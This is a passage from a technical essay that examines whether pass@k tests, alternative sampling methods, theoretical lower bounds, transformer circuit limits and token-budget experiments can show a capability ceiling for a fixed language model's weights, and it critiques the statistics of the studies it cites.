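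Their results for the original model are more relevant to fixed models. On 100 questions that compare two things, it solved 6% in 64 attempts without search and 84% when each attempt allowed one search. Some of that gain comes from outside information in the search results. But most comparison questions in this benchmark have yes-or-no answers or name two candidates, so guessing should have solved nearly all of them in 64 attempts. The model probably solved only 6% because the prompt told it to search and it kept trying to do so instead of answering. If so, the low score is a result of the prompt and is weak evidence about what the weights can do.

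Extra rounds can also make an agent perform worse. Zhai and colleagues argue that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T grows, because an agent can leave extra rounds unused. But in their measurements, the original model's success rate per attempt on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. The argument holds for the best method in a class, which can always stop early, but a particular agent may behave differently when it has more rounds. A capability ceiling depends on the best method, so one agent's curve doesn't show where the ceiling is.

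### What zero successes show

As k goes to infinity, pass@k approaches 1 for every problem with an answer that fits within the length limit, because untruncated sampling can produce any finite string. The limit therefore does not separate easy problems from impossible ones. This is true even of a model that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a model writes a particular 20-token answer once in 10^100 attempts on average. By the definition above, every problem whose answer fits within the length limit then lies inside every model's boundary, and training could never expand that boundary.

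Truncated sampling avoids this result, but the boundary it produces as k grows comes from the sampling rule. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a setting of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Some answers then have a probability of exactly zero. Raising the setting to 1 gives those answers a positive probability without changing the weights.

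Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomically large k would let even random text succeed. They rest their case on realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. This is reasonable, but it replaces the limit with a finite test, and a finite test supports only a statistical bound. If all of n independent attempts fail, then with 95% confidence

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If a model fails a task in all 1,000 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate per attempt is below about 0.3%. But the same bound allows a chance of up to 95% that the model succeeds at least once in another 1,000 attempts (pass@1,000), which is almost no limit. To show with 95% confidence that pass@k is below 5%, a tester needs about 58 times k attempts, all of them failures, which is about 58,000 for k = 1,000.

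Pass@k is a real ceiling for anyone who draws k samples from the same model with the same prompt and settings, and no later invention can change that. But this class of methods is very narrow, and a user can leave it by changing one setting.

### Other ways of sampling the same weights

A pass@k curve depends on the decoding method as well as the model. Greedy decoding is the simplest example. It gives the same answer every time, so its pass@k is the same at every k, and if that answer is wrong, more attempts won't help. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured success rates for four models at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. They found many fairly easy questions that greedy decoding got wrong but that a little randomness was enough to solve.

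The choice of temperature can also matter even when every setting samples randomly. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. At a temperature of 0.7, going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples per problem added no valid solutions, but spreading about the same number of samples over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 solved two more problems. This raised the share of problems solved to 73.3%, from 60.0% with 1,024 samples at the default temperature of 0.6, though it also used twelve times as many samples.

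Wu and colleagues describe some problems as solvable only at particular temperatures, but their counts don't establish this. In their main example, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true rate at both settings were 2 in 1,024, a set of 1,024 samples would still contain no successes about 14% of the time. Orly and colleagues' larger samples suggest that success rates change gradually with temperature. For nearly every question, the success rate has a single peak, either at temperature zero or above it. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but its advantage was much smaller when they tuned the single temperature to k.

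Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) noticed that a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base began its answers with "Alright". When they made the original model begin the same way, its pass@16 on 120 AIME problems rose from 30% to 35%. A single token adds at most about 17 bits of outside information, too little to encode the answers to six more problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) had the model write varied observations and plans before any code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method raised pass@200 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 60.6% with standard repeated sampling to 77.0%.

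#### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed the sampling much more and left the weights alone. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely solutions even likelier, they reasoned, a sampler might be able to do the same without training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability p(x) that the model gives to each whole answer x to a power α, then rescales:

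new probability of x ∝ p(x)^α

Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but gives a different result. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. One opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and the other leads to three answers with probabilities of 20% each. Low-temperature sampling with α = 2 (a temperature of 0.5) gives the openings weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so it picks the first 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer, so the weights are 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², and it picks the first opening 57% of the time. Power sampling favours an opening that leads to one strong answer over one that leads to several weaker answers.

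Computing these probabilities directly would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that needs only ratios of probabilities. The program drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. After ten steps, it extends the draft and repeats. The method needs access to token probabilities, but no checker or training. With α = 4, it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

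The table shows the share of problems solved with one final answer on MATH500 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The last column shows results for the models after GRPO training on mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
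| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

A tester who measured only ordinary sampling would have greatly underestimated what these weights can do. But in all four rows, most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, which any tester could have tried.

Power sampling improves pass@k more at small k than at large k. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that it gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a higher pass@k than ordinary sampling at small k, and that the two methods were level at large k. Zhang and colleagues repeated the method on other models and again found better first answers on MATH500. But with eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and more of its answers ended in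 repetition or without a final result.

This pattern makes sense because sharpening helps when the model already gives correct solutions a relatively high probability. If the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability, sharpening makes that answer more common. The results therefore refute a ceiling based on first attempts but not one based on pass@k at large k. The sampler may also improve. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, reports that cutting drafts at decision points improves the same models' results.

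### Training past an apparent zero

Some models have gone from no successes in many attempts to near-perfect scores after further training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles around Manufactoria, an old game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions during its original training. On one family of 100 test puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 0%. It failed every one of at least 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence.

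GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward stalled, as expected from the argument about groups of failures. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test that a program passed. This alone never produced reliable solutions, but it guided the model enough to find an occasional complete one. After they switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

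Cai and colleagues reached a similar result by adding worked solutions. They used 256 attempts to find problems at or beyond a model's apparent boundary, trained the model on a few teacher-written solutions to such problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. They cautiously call pass@256 an "empirical proxy" for the boundary.

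These experiments show that a developer cannot infer from a zero on a pass@k test what a small amount of training can add. They are only indirect evidence about the original weights, because the model that succeeds has different weights. The training also supplies outside information. Each step in Sun and colleagues' standard setup graded 768 programs, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 verdicts, in addition to the partial credit given earlier. That may be enough to teach a strategy that the original weights did not contain. An inference method that solved the puzzles with the original weights, such as a prompt explaining the general strategy, would be direct evidence, though the explanation would still count as outside information.

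### Finding an answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k samples is correct, even if only someone with the answer key could tell which one. A user with a real problem usually has no answer key, and needs another way to check the samples to benefit from the extra attempts. For many tasks, such as choosing a medical diagnosis or planning an experiment, there may be no way to check, because nobody can try out every candidate.

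Without a checker, one option is to take the most common answer. This works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. But if the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes it more likely that the wrong answer is chosen.

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers an imperfect checker accepts can be wrong. Suppose a checker for the problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 100,000 samples, it will accept about 10 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has only about a 1% chance of being right, even though pass@k at k = 100,000 is over 99.9%.

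The model's confidence may not help identify correct solutions to such problems. Wu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of Qwen3-4B's next-token predictions as it generated solutions. On easier problems, correct solutions tended to show less uncertainty than wrong ones at higher temperatures. On one hard problem, where only two of 1,024 solutions were correct, uncertainty did not distinguish those two from the wrong ones. A better way to read the model's activations might identify them, as probes have done for some facts that never appeared in models' outputs.

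When answers are short, much of a model's pass@k score can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 tries and is almost certain to find it in 13,312. Using the answer key to pick one of 1,024 samples can add up to 10 bits of information, about as much as an AIME answer contains. Wu and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5, review the reasoning behind rare correct answers. It rejected all the apparent new solutions found after the first 1,024 samples. Without that review, the pass@k curve would have kept rising because of guesses. Guessing is less of a problem for programming tasks, since a random program almost never passes a good set of tests.

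A method that draws k independent samples and returns one of them unchanged can't succeed more often than pass@k for that sampler, however well it chooses. This limit doesn't apply to methods that combine parts of several samples or select before an answer is complete. MAKER, the voting scaffold for the Towers of Hanoi, used a vote to select each move, and so solved a 20-disk puzzle that whole, unchecked attempts would almost certainly have failed at any feasible k.

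## Theorems that bind every method with restricted access

The limit on picking one answer from k samples holds for every selection rule, including rules nobody has written, because its proof uses only the fact that the rule receives k samples and returns one of them. Theorists have proved similar limits for much wider classes of methods. They fix what a method may request from the model, such as one sample for a given prompt, and allow it unlimited computation between requests. Then they count how many requests the task requires, which is called its query complexity.

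The guessing bound is the simplest example, with each try at the lock as one request.

### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how much searching is left when a language model guides the search. It compares the model with a target distribution, an idealised source of good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as the largest ratio between the two probabilities, over all prompts x and responses y:

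coverage coefficient = max of (target probability of y given x) / (model's probability of y given x)

If the target always gives one particular proof and the model produces that proof once in 10,000 samples, the coefficient is 10,000, which is also the average number of samples needed to get the proof. With a single correct response, the coefficient is therefore the inverse of the success rate per attempt that determines pass@k.

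When several responses are acceptable, one rare response can set the maximum ratio. Suppose the target gives response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time, while the model gives A 50% of the time and B 0.001% of the time. The ratios are 1.98 and 1,000, so the coefficient is 1,000, although anyone who accepts A needs only about two samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the ratios, weighting each by the target's probability, which gives about 12 here.

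### The hidden response

Theorem 2.1 of Foster and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of samples in terms of the coverage coefficient. A learner draws responses to a prompt and can request a reward, or quality score, for any of them. It has to find a distribution that earns a high reward without straying too far from the original model, where a parameter β sets the penalty for straying. The best distribution is proportional to the model's probability for each response times exp(reward/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of a response's probability under this distribution to its probability under the model can't exceed exp(1/β), so a small β allows a large coverage coefficient.

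Each response also has d numerical features, which the learner sees only after sampling that response. The learner may choose a list θ of d numbers and sample from an adjusted model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

model's probability × exp(θ · features / β)

This is similar to retraining only the last layer of a network, so the learner in the theorem has more freedom than an inference method for a fixed model.

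The proof uses a single prompt with one high-reward response hidden among many others. The original model rarely produces this response, and an adjusted model is likely to produce it only if θ points almost exactly in a secret direction. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension of θ. The learner can either search through them or sample from the original model until the hidden response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

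Now take any algorithm that succeeds on all problems of this kind with at most Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. It must either request at least Y/8 rewards or draw a number of samples that is at least proportional to

min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* )

The first term reflects the number of samples needed to search through directions, and the second reflects the cap that β puts on the coefficient. With β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, both are about 7 × 10^10. So if C* is a million, the algorithm needs a million samples, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. Requesting Y/8 rewards instead is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token responses.

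Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of samples grows in proportion to the coefficient, apart from factors that depend on the other parameters. Future methods with the same access therefore can't improve much on this algorithm's dependence on coverage, at least if they must work on every problem of this kind.

A small change in access can remove the bound. The theorem assumes that the learner can't query the probability of a text, which power sampling relies on. It also treats each response as a unit. Suppose the model gives each correct token in a 90-token response a probability of one half. The coefficient for the whole response is 2^90, or about 10^27, but the largest ratio for any single token is 2. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues can restart from any partial response. Under an extra assumption about the form of the target distribution, the computation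 it needs is polynomial in this single-token ratio.

Dividing a task into parts has a similar effect. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies computations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input, as in modular arithmetic. Its method solves short blocks and joins them, so it needs good coverage only over a block. If each step had a probability of one half, the coefficient for a block of nine steps would be 512. The method retrains the model as it goes, so it isn't an inference method for fixed weights, but MAKER divided the Towers of Hanoi into single moves without retraining.

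### Sampling from any prefix

Restarting from partial answers doesn't always help. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study samplers that can draw the next token after any prefix and query a reward model, which scores partial answers. A sampler has to produce each complete answer of T tokens with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the answer's final score. It may be off by at most 1/3 in total variation distance, which means the probability of any set of answers may be wrong by at most 1/3. The score can change by at most a factor of L from one token to the next.

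In the hard cases there are B = L possible tokens, and the base model picks each with equal probability. Each case has a secret prefix, chosen at random, that is two-thirds as long as a full answer. The reward model gives all partial answers the same score until they reach that length. After that, each token multiplies the score by L if the answer began with the secret prefix and divides it by L if it did not. The scores therefore give no guidance while the sampler is choosing the prefix. Answers that begin with the secret prefix make up just over half of the target distribution, so a sampler within the permitted error must produce one of them more than 1/6 of the time.

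Suppose the sampler visits at most Q prefixes of this length. A "no-guess" rule forbids it to output an answer unless it has visited every prefix of that answer. As with tries at the lock, its visits amount to a list of Q candidates, so

probability of finding the secret prefix ≤ Q / B^(2T/3)

With B = 2 and T = 90, there are 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18, possible secrets. A sampler that visits a trillion prefixes finds the right one with probability at most 8.7 × 10^−7. To reach a probability of 1/6, it would have to visit at least 1.9 × 10^17 prefixes.

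This is the same guessing bound, applied to a 60-bit secret. The counting argument works if the sampler can look up scores only for prefixes it has visited, but the formal statement omits this necessary condition. Zhu and Lu define an algorithm as taking the reward model as an input, which would allow an algorithm to inspect all the scores at once and find the secret without sampling anything.

A better reward model makes the task much easier. The Bellman error, ε, measures how far the score of a partial answer can be from the average score after one more token. In terms of ε, the lower bound is proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 90 and ε = 1/90, that expression is less than 2, so it is no obstacle. Zhu and Lu prove that sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method that keeps many partial answers and copies the promising ones, is then fast enough. For L = 2 and an error of 1/3, their formula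 gives about 3.2 million partial answers in parallel, or about 280 million token draws in total. A reward model that is informative from the start reduces the work by a factor of several hundred million.

### The order of the quantifiers

The lower bounds on sampling have the form "for every method, there is a problem in this family on which the method fails". A capability ceiling for a fixed model would have to show that every method fails on a particular problem with that model, which is much stronger and doesn't follow from the sampling bounds. For example, if there is one lock for each of the 10^12 twelve-digit codes, no list of a million codes opens more than one lock in a million, but every lock still has a code that opens it on the first try.

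A method built for one known model may contain the missing hint. In the example with 90 tokens, a sampler that has the secret prefix in its program needs only 90 draws. Even a partial hint of 20 bits, slightly more than one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry, raises the limit for a trillion visits from less than one in a million to about 91%. People who study a model for months can learn which openings tend to lead to good answers and put that knowledge into a prompt.

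The theorem becomes a ceiling if the secret is random and the method's designers have no information about it, or if the claim limits how much information they may have. This works for a code drawn after the method is complete, but not for a model that has been public for a year, because nobody knows how many bits people have learned about it.

Zhu and Lu's count is an average over all the secrets, so any given method fails on nearly every member of the family, not just on one bad case. Real tasks may not resemble a typical member, though, because the family is designed to have no structure that a method could use. Its base model chooses tokens uniformly, and its scores are uninformative for the first two-thirds of the answer. A trained model is useful because its probabilities do contain information about which continuations are good.

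Huang and colleagues come closer to the order that a ceiling needs, since their lower bound starts with a fixed prompt and a fixed base model. An algorithm has an imperfect reward model and tries to score well on the true reward. Let e² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses, and let C be a limit of at least 16 on the averaged coverage coefficient. Then for every algorithm there are a true reward and a reward model for which the algorithm falls short of some target distribution by at least

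¼ × √(C × e²)

With C = 100 and e² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 or higher, and no amount of computation removes it. This holds for the model at hand, but the true reward, which determines what counts as a good answer, is chosen after the algorithm. The result therefore shows that every algorithm fails on some task, but not that they all fail on the same task, specified in advance, as a capability ceiling requires.

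Limits on the number of samples also don't apply to people who have the weights. They can compute the model's output probabilities without sampling, or read its activations, as Gekhman and colleagues' probe did. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce the restrictions that these theorems assume.

### Limits from the architecture

Some theorems hold for every setting of the weights and every prompt. They are based on the structure of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information goes through each layer once in a forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

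He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use this to define an upper limit on accuracy. They build on a 2023 result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which represents a forward pass as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit belongs to a class called TC⁰. Its depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays constant as the input length n grows, and its size grows at most as a power of n. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The result assumes that the network's internal numbers have a precision of about log n bits. The ceiling is then

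highest accuracy of any circuit with depth at most d and size at most n^s

where d and s are constants that depend on the model and the method.

A method that runs the model a constant number of times, with other shallow computations in between, is itself a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed this ceiling. Because the limit is on computation rather than access, reading or steering activations doesn't get around it, and neither does retraining, as long as the whole procedure stays shallow. Running many copies in parallel doesn't get around it either, because that makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

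The clearest example is a task about rearranging five objects. The input is a list of n rearrangements, each from a set of 60, and the answer is their combined effect. Tracking the current arrangement solves the task in n steps. For shallow circuits on long lists, He and colleagues put the upper limit on accuracy at the level of guessing, 1/60 or about 1.7%.

With log n bits of precision, this ceiling depends on an unproven conjecture. David Barrington showed in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects can simulate every circuit in NC¹, a class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes are equal, a shallow circuit can solve the task. For transformers with constant precision, the ceiling holds without the conjecture because their forward passes fall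 in AC⁰, a weaker class without majority gates.

The theorem is also asymptotic, so it covers only sufficiently long inputs, and the length at which it begins to apply can depend on d and s. It gives no number for a particular model with, say, 100 layers. At any single input length, a shallow circuit with a large enough table could store all the answers. A real model's context window may also be too short for the theorem to apply. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers that answered without writing out steps did well on short lists but fell to the ceiling on longer ones. Adding layers moved this drop to longer lists.

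Extra tokens lift the limit. When the model reads back a token it has written, the information passes through all the layers again, so the depth of the computation grows with the number of tokens written. Small transformers solved lists of 8 to 128 items perfectly when they were trained to write the running result after each rearrangement. Accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the written steps before the answer. A tool also lifts the limit, since a few lines of ordinary code can combine the rearrangements.

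He and colleagues prove that any shallow procedure for imitating a model's chain of steps differs from the real chains, in total variation distance, by at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always solves the rearrangement task, this lower bound is about 59/60. A future method that drafts all the steps in a fixed number of parallel rounds would therefore almost never write the steps the model writes.

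They also erased the reasoning of open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. But nobody knows the ceilings for those problems, and a model trained to rely on its written reasoning may do badly without it even when one pass could be enough to solve the problem.

### How many reasoning steps a task needs

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on how many steps a task requires when a constant number is too few. The bounds apply to an abstract machine that represents a transformer as a communication problem. If the text is cut at any point, the machine can use everything after the cut to produce the next token, but it receives only a summary of *a* bits and up to *b* individual tokens from before the cut. Both *a* and *b* stay constant as the input grows.

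Three tasks each require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The first is to decide whether a string of n bits has more ones than zeros. The second is to find two numbers in a list that, when added to the last number, give a required total in modular arithmetic. The third is to determine whether a route connects two points in a network.

The proofs construct two inputs that have different answers but that the machine cannot distinguish. If a is 10, there are 1,024 possible summaries, so among 1,025 beginnings at least two have the same summary. The proofs fill both beginnings with shared tokens that attract the machine's attention, so the individual tokens the machine looks up also match. They then add an ending for which the two correct answers differ. Each reasoning token adds a step at which the machine could distinguish the inputs, so the construction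 has to keep them indistinguishable at every step. It can do this until the number of reasoning tokens is proportional to n.

These bounds hold however the machine computes its summary, even if it can solve problems that no computer can solve. But they assume that a and b stay constant, which is a hypothesis about transformers. In the circuit model, a single majority gate can do the first task, which is to decide whether most of the bits are ones. Whether that task needs many reasoning tokens therefore depends on which model better describes a real network.

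The experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues favour their hypothesis for current models. GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more, and tight token limits made performance much worse. This is evidence about how these models work now, and a different prompt might make them use fewer tokens. A model with a code interpreter can count the ones by running a one-line program.

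### The multiplication and proof tasks

For multiplication, the coverage coefficient depends heavily on how the model works out the answer. If it had to write the 100-digit product directly and could do no better than chance on any digit, the coefficient would be about 10^100. If it writes out the single-digit products with 99.9% accuracy on each and adds them without mistakes, it succeeds 8% of the time, and the coefficient is about 12. Since the weights are the same in both cases, a large coefficient under one prompt doesn't limit what the model can do under other prompts.

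The architecture doesn't provide a ceiling either. Circuit theorists have known since the 1980s that TC⁰ contains multiplication, so at log n precision a shallow circuit can reach 100% accuracy. A particular model may still be unable to multiply in one pass, but the theorem doesn't establish that. With constant precision, a single pass must eventually fail because AC⁰ circuits can't multiply correctly at every length. This result doesn't show that the failures begin at 50 digits, and a few thousand written steps or a calculator would get around the limit anyway.

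For the proof task, suppose a proof consists of 90 choices between two options, and the checker only accepts or rejects the finished proof. If the correct choices are random and the model has no preference between the options, a trillion attempts have about an 8 × 10^−16 chance of finding the proof. Real proof checkers usually give more feedback, such as a list of what remains to be proved, which a scaffold can use to score partial proofs. A useful lemma suggested by a mathematician may also settle many choices at once. The lower bounds on sampling hold for a problem drawn at random after the method is fixed, so they don't apply directly to an existing conjecture.

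Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-hard in standard formal systems, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that no chain of reasoning whose length is polynomial in n can solve an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies only to methods that must judge every statement correctly. If a particular statement has a ten-page proof, ten pages of tokens are enough to write it down, and no known theorem gives the probability that a given model will find it.

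## Ceilings estimated from measurements, and safety margins

Where no theorem gives a ceiling, testers can try to find one by experiment. They can give a model more compute until its score stops rising, or estimate how many useful methods their search has missed. A developer could act on a measured ceiling that holds only with high probability, provided the measurements show how high that probability is.

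### Raising the token budget

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than most published evaluations allow. Their main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many subjects). They also used results from two cybersecurity tests that AISI had already run, one with ten models and one with five.

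Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When a transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary so that it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run got credit for the best one. The scaffold reported whether each answer was right in half the runs, and confirmed only that the answer was saved in the other half.

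The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the cap in this study. The last column divides that rise by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
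| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its budget rose by little more than a third. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold, so its 0.3-point gain is much better evidence that longer runs don't help there. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so 11.7 points is less than a problem and a half. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 without it. That feedback is outside information that a user with a new question usually lacks.

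Growth was most persistent in cybersecurity. One of the two tests has 71 tasks in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, models solved about 8% of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

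AISI says this is because longer tasks need more tokens. Across its cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The other cyber test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

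### What makes a curve level off

If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute. A ceiling would need a curve that has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

In the study, a curve counts as having reached a plateau if its score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. That half doubles the tokens used, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, so it must have added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models reached a plateau on HealthBench within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models reached a plateau early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a plateau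 at a low score, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview reached one at a high score.

A small test can produce a plateau by chance. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs at each, a single success adds 1.7 points to the score, so a curve counts as flat only if none of the 60 runs first succeeded in the second half of its budget. But if each run had a nearly 5% chance of such a late success, 60 independent runs would still contain none about 5% of the time. A flat curve is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with growth of up to about 16 points per tenfold increase in budget.

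A plateau can end even if it was measured perfectly. Suppose a scaffold searches for the twelve-digit code by trying candidates in order at a lock. Its chance of success is 0.05% after half a billion tries and 0.1% after a billion, a rate of less than 0.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in tries. This curve counts as flat under the study's rule, yet with a budget a thousand times as large, the scaffold would certainly find the code.

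The scaffold's stopping rule can also flatten a curve. To save tokens, the team stopped a run when a separate model judged that three answers in a row were essentially the same. Without feedback, 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs and all of the HealthBench runs ended this way, so a larger token budget would not have changed those runs. A scaffold that suggested a new approach when the model repeated itself might have used the remaining tokens better.

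A model's score can also change when the scaffold divides the same number of tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The share of tasks solved rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted an above-median score as a success. HealthBench gained the most from the split, although longer runs had added almost nothing there. Getting these gains in practice requires a checker that can pick out the best answer. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget lowered the scores of three of the newer models, so the best division depends on both the model and the task.

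McFadyen and colleagues conclude that weak growth is "a property of our protocol" and that other scaffolds, tools or ways of dividing compute might produce larger gains. A plateau can support a ceiling for one scaffold over the range of budgets tested, but the claim under test covers a much wider class of methods, A.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, interprets the flattening of such curves as evidence of a real limit. He examined whether extra inference compute could make up for restrictions on training compute during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

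He used published results for many models on four benchmarks. He sorted the results into eight bands by how many tokens the model used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. The resulting line rises less and less steeply as token use grows, for models from every half-year in the data. Newer models score higher and use more tokens before they peak. He concludes that if the trend holds, a model's training compute sets an upper limit on what inference can add.

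He also estimates how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached a score of 0.70 with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which means that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 25 times as much inference compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

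This exchange rate comes from a single score on a single benchmark, and it isn't evidence of a limit. If it held at every scale, a small model could match any larger one given enough tokens. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10^24 operations would match one trained with 10^27 by using about 16,000 times as many tokens. A limit exists only if the exchange eventually stops working, and Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for that is that the curves flatten.

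Diminishing returns don't establish a limit either. A score that rises five points with every tenfold increase in tokens gains less and less from each additional token, but it keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Scores near 100% also have to flatten, whatever the model's ability, because they can't go any higher than 100%.

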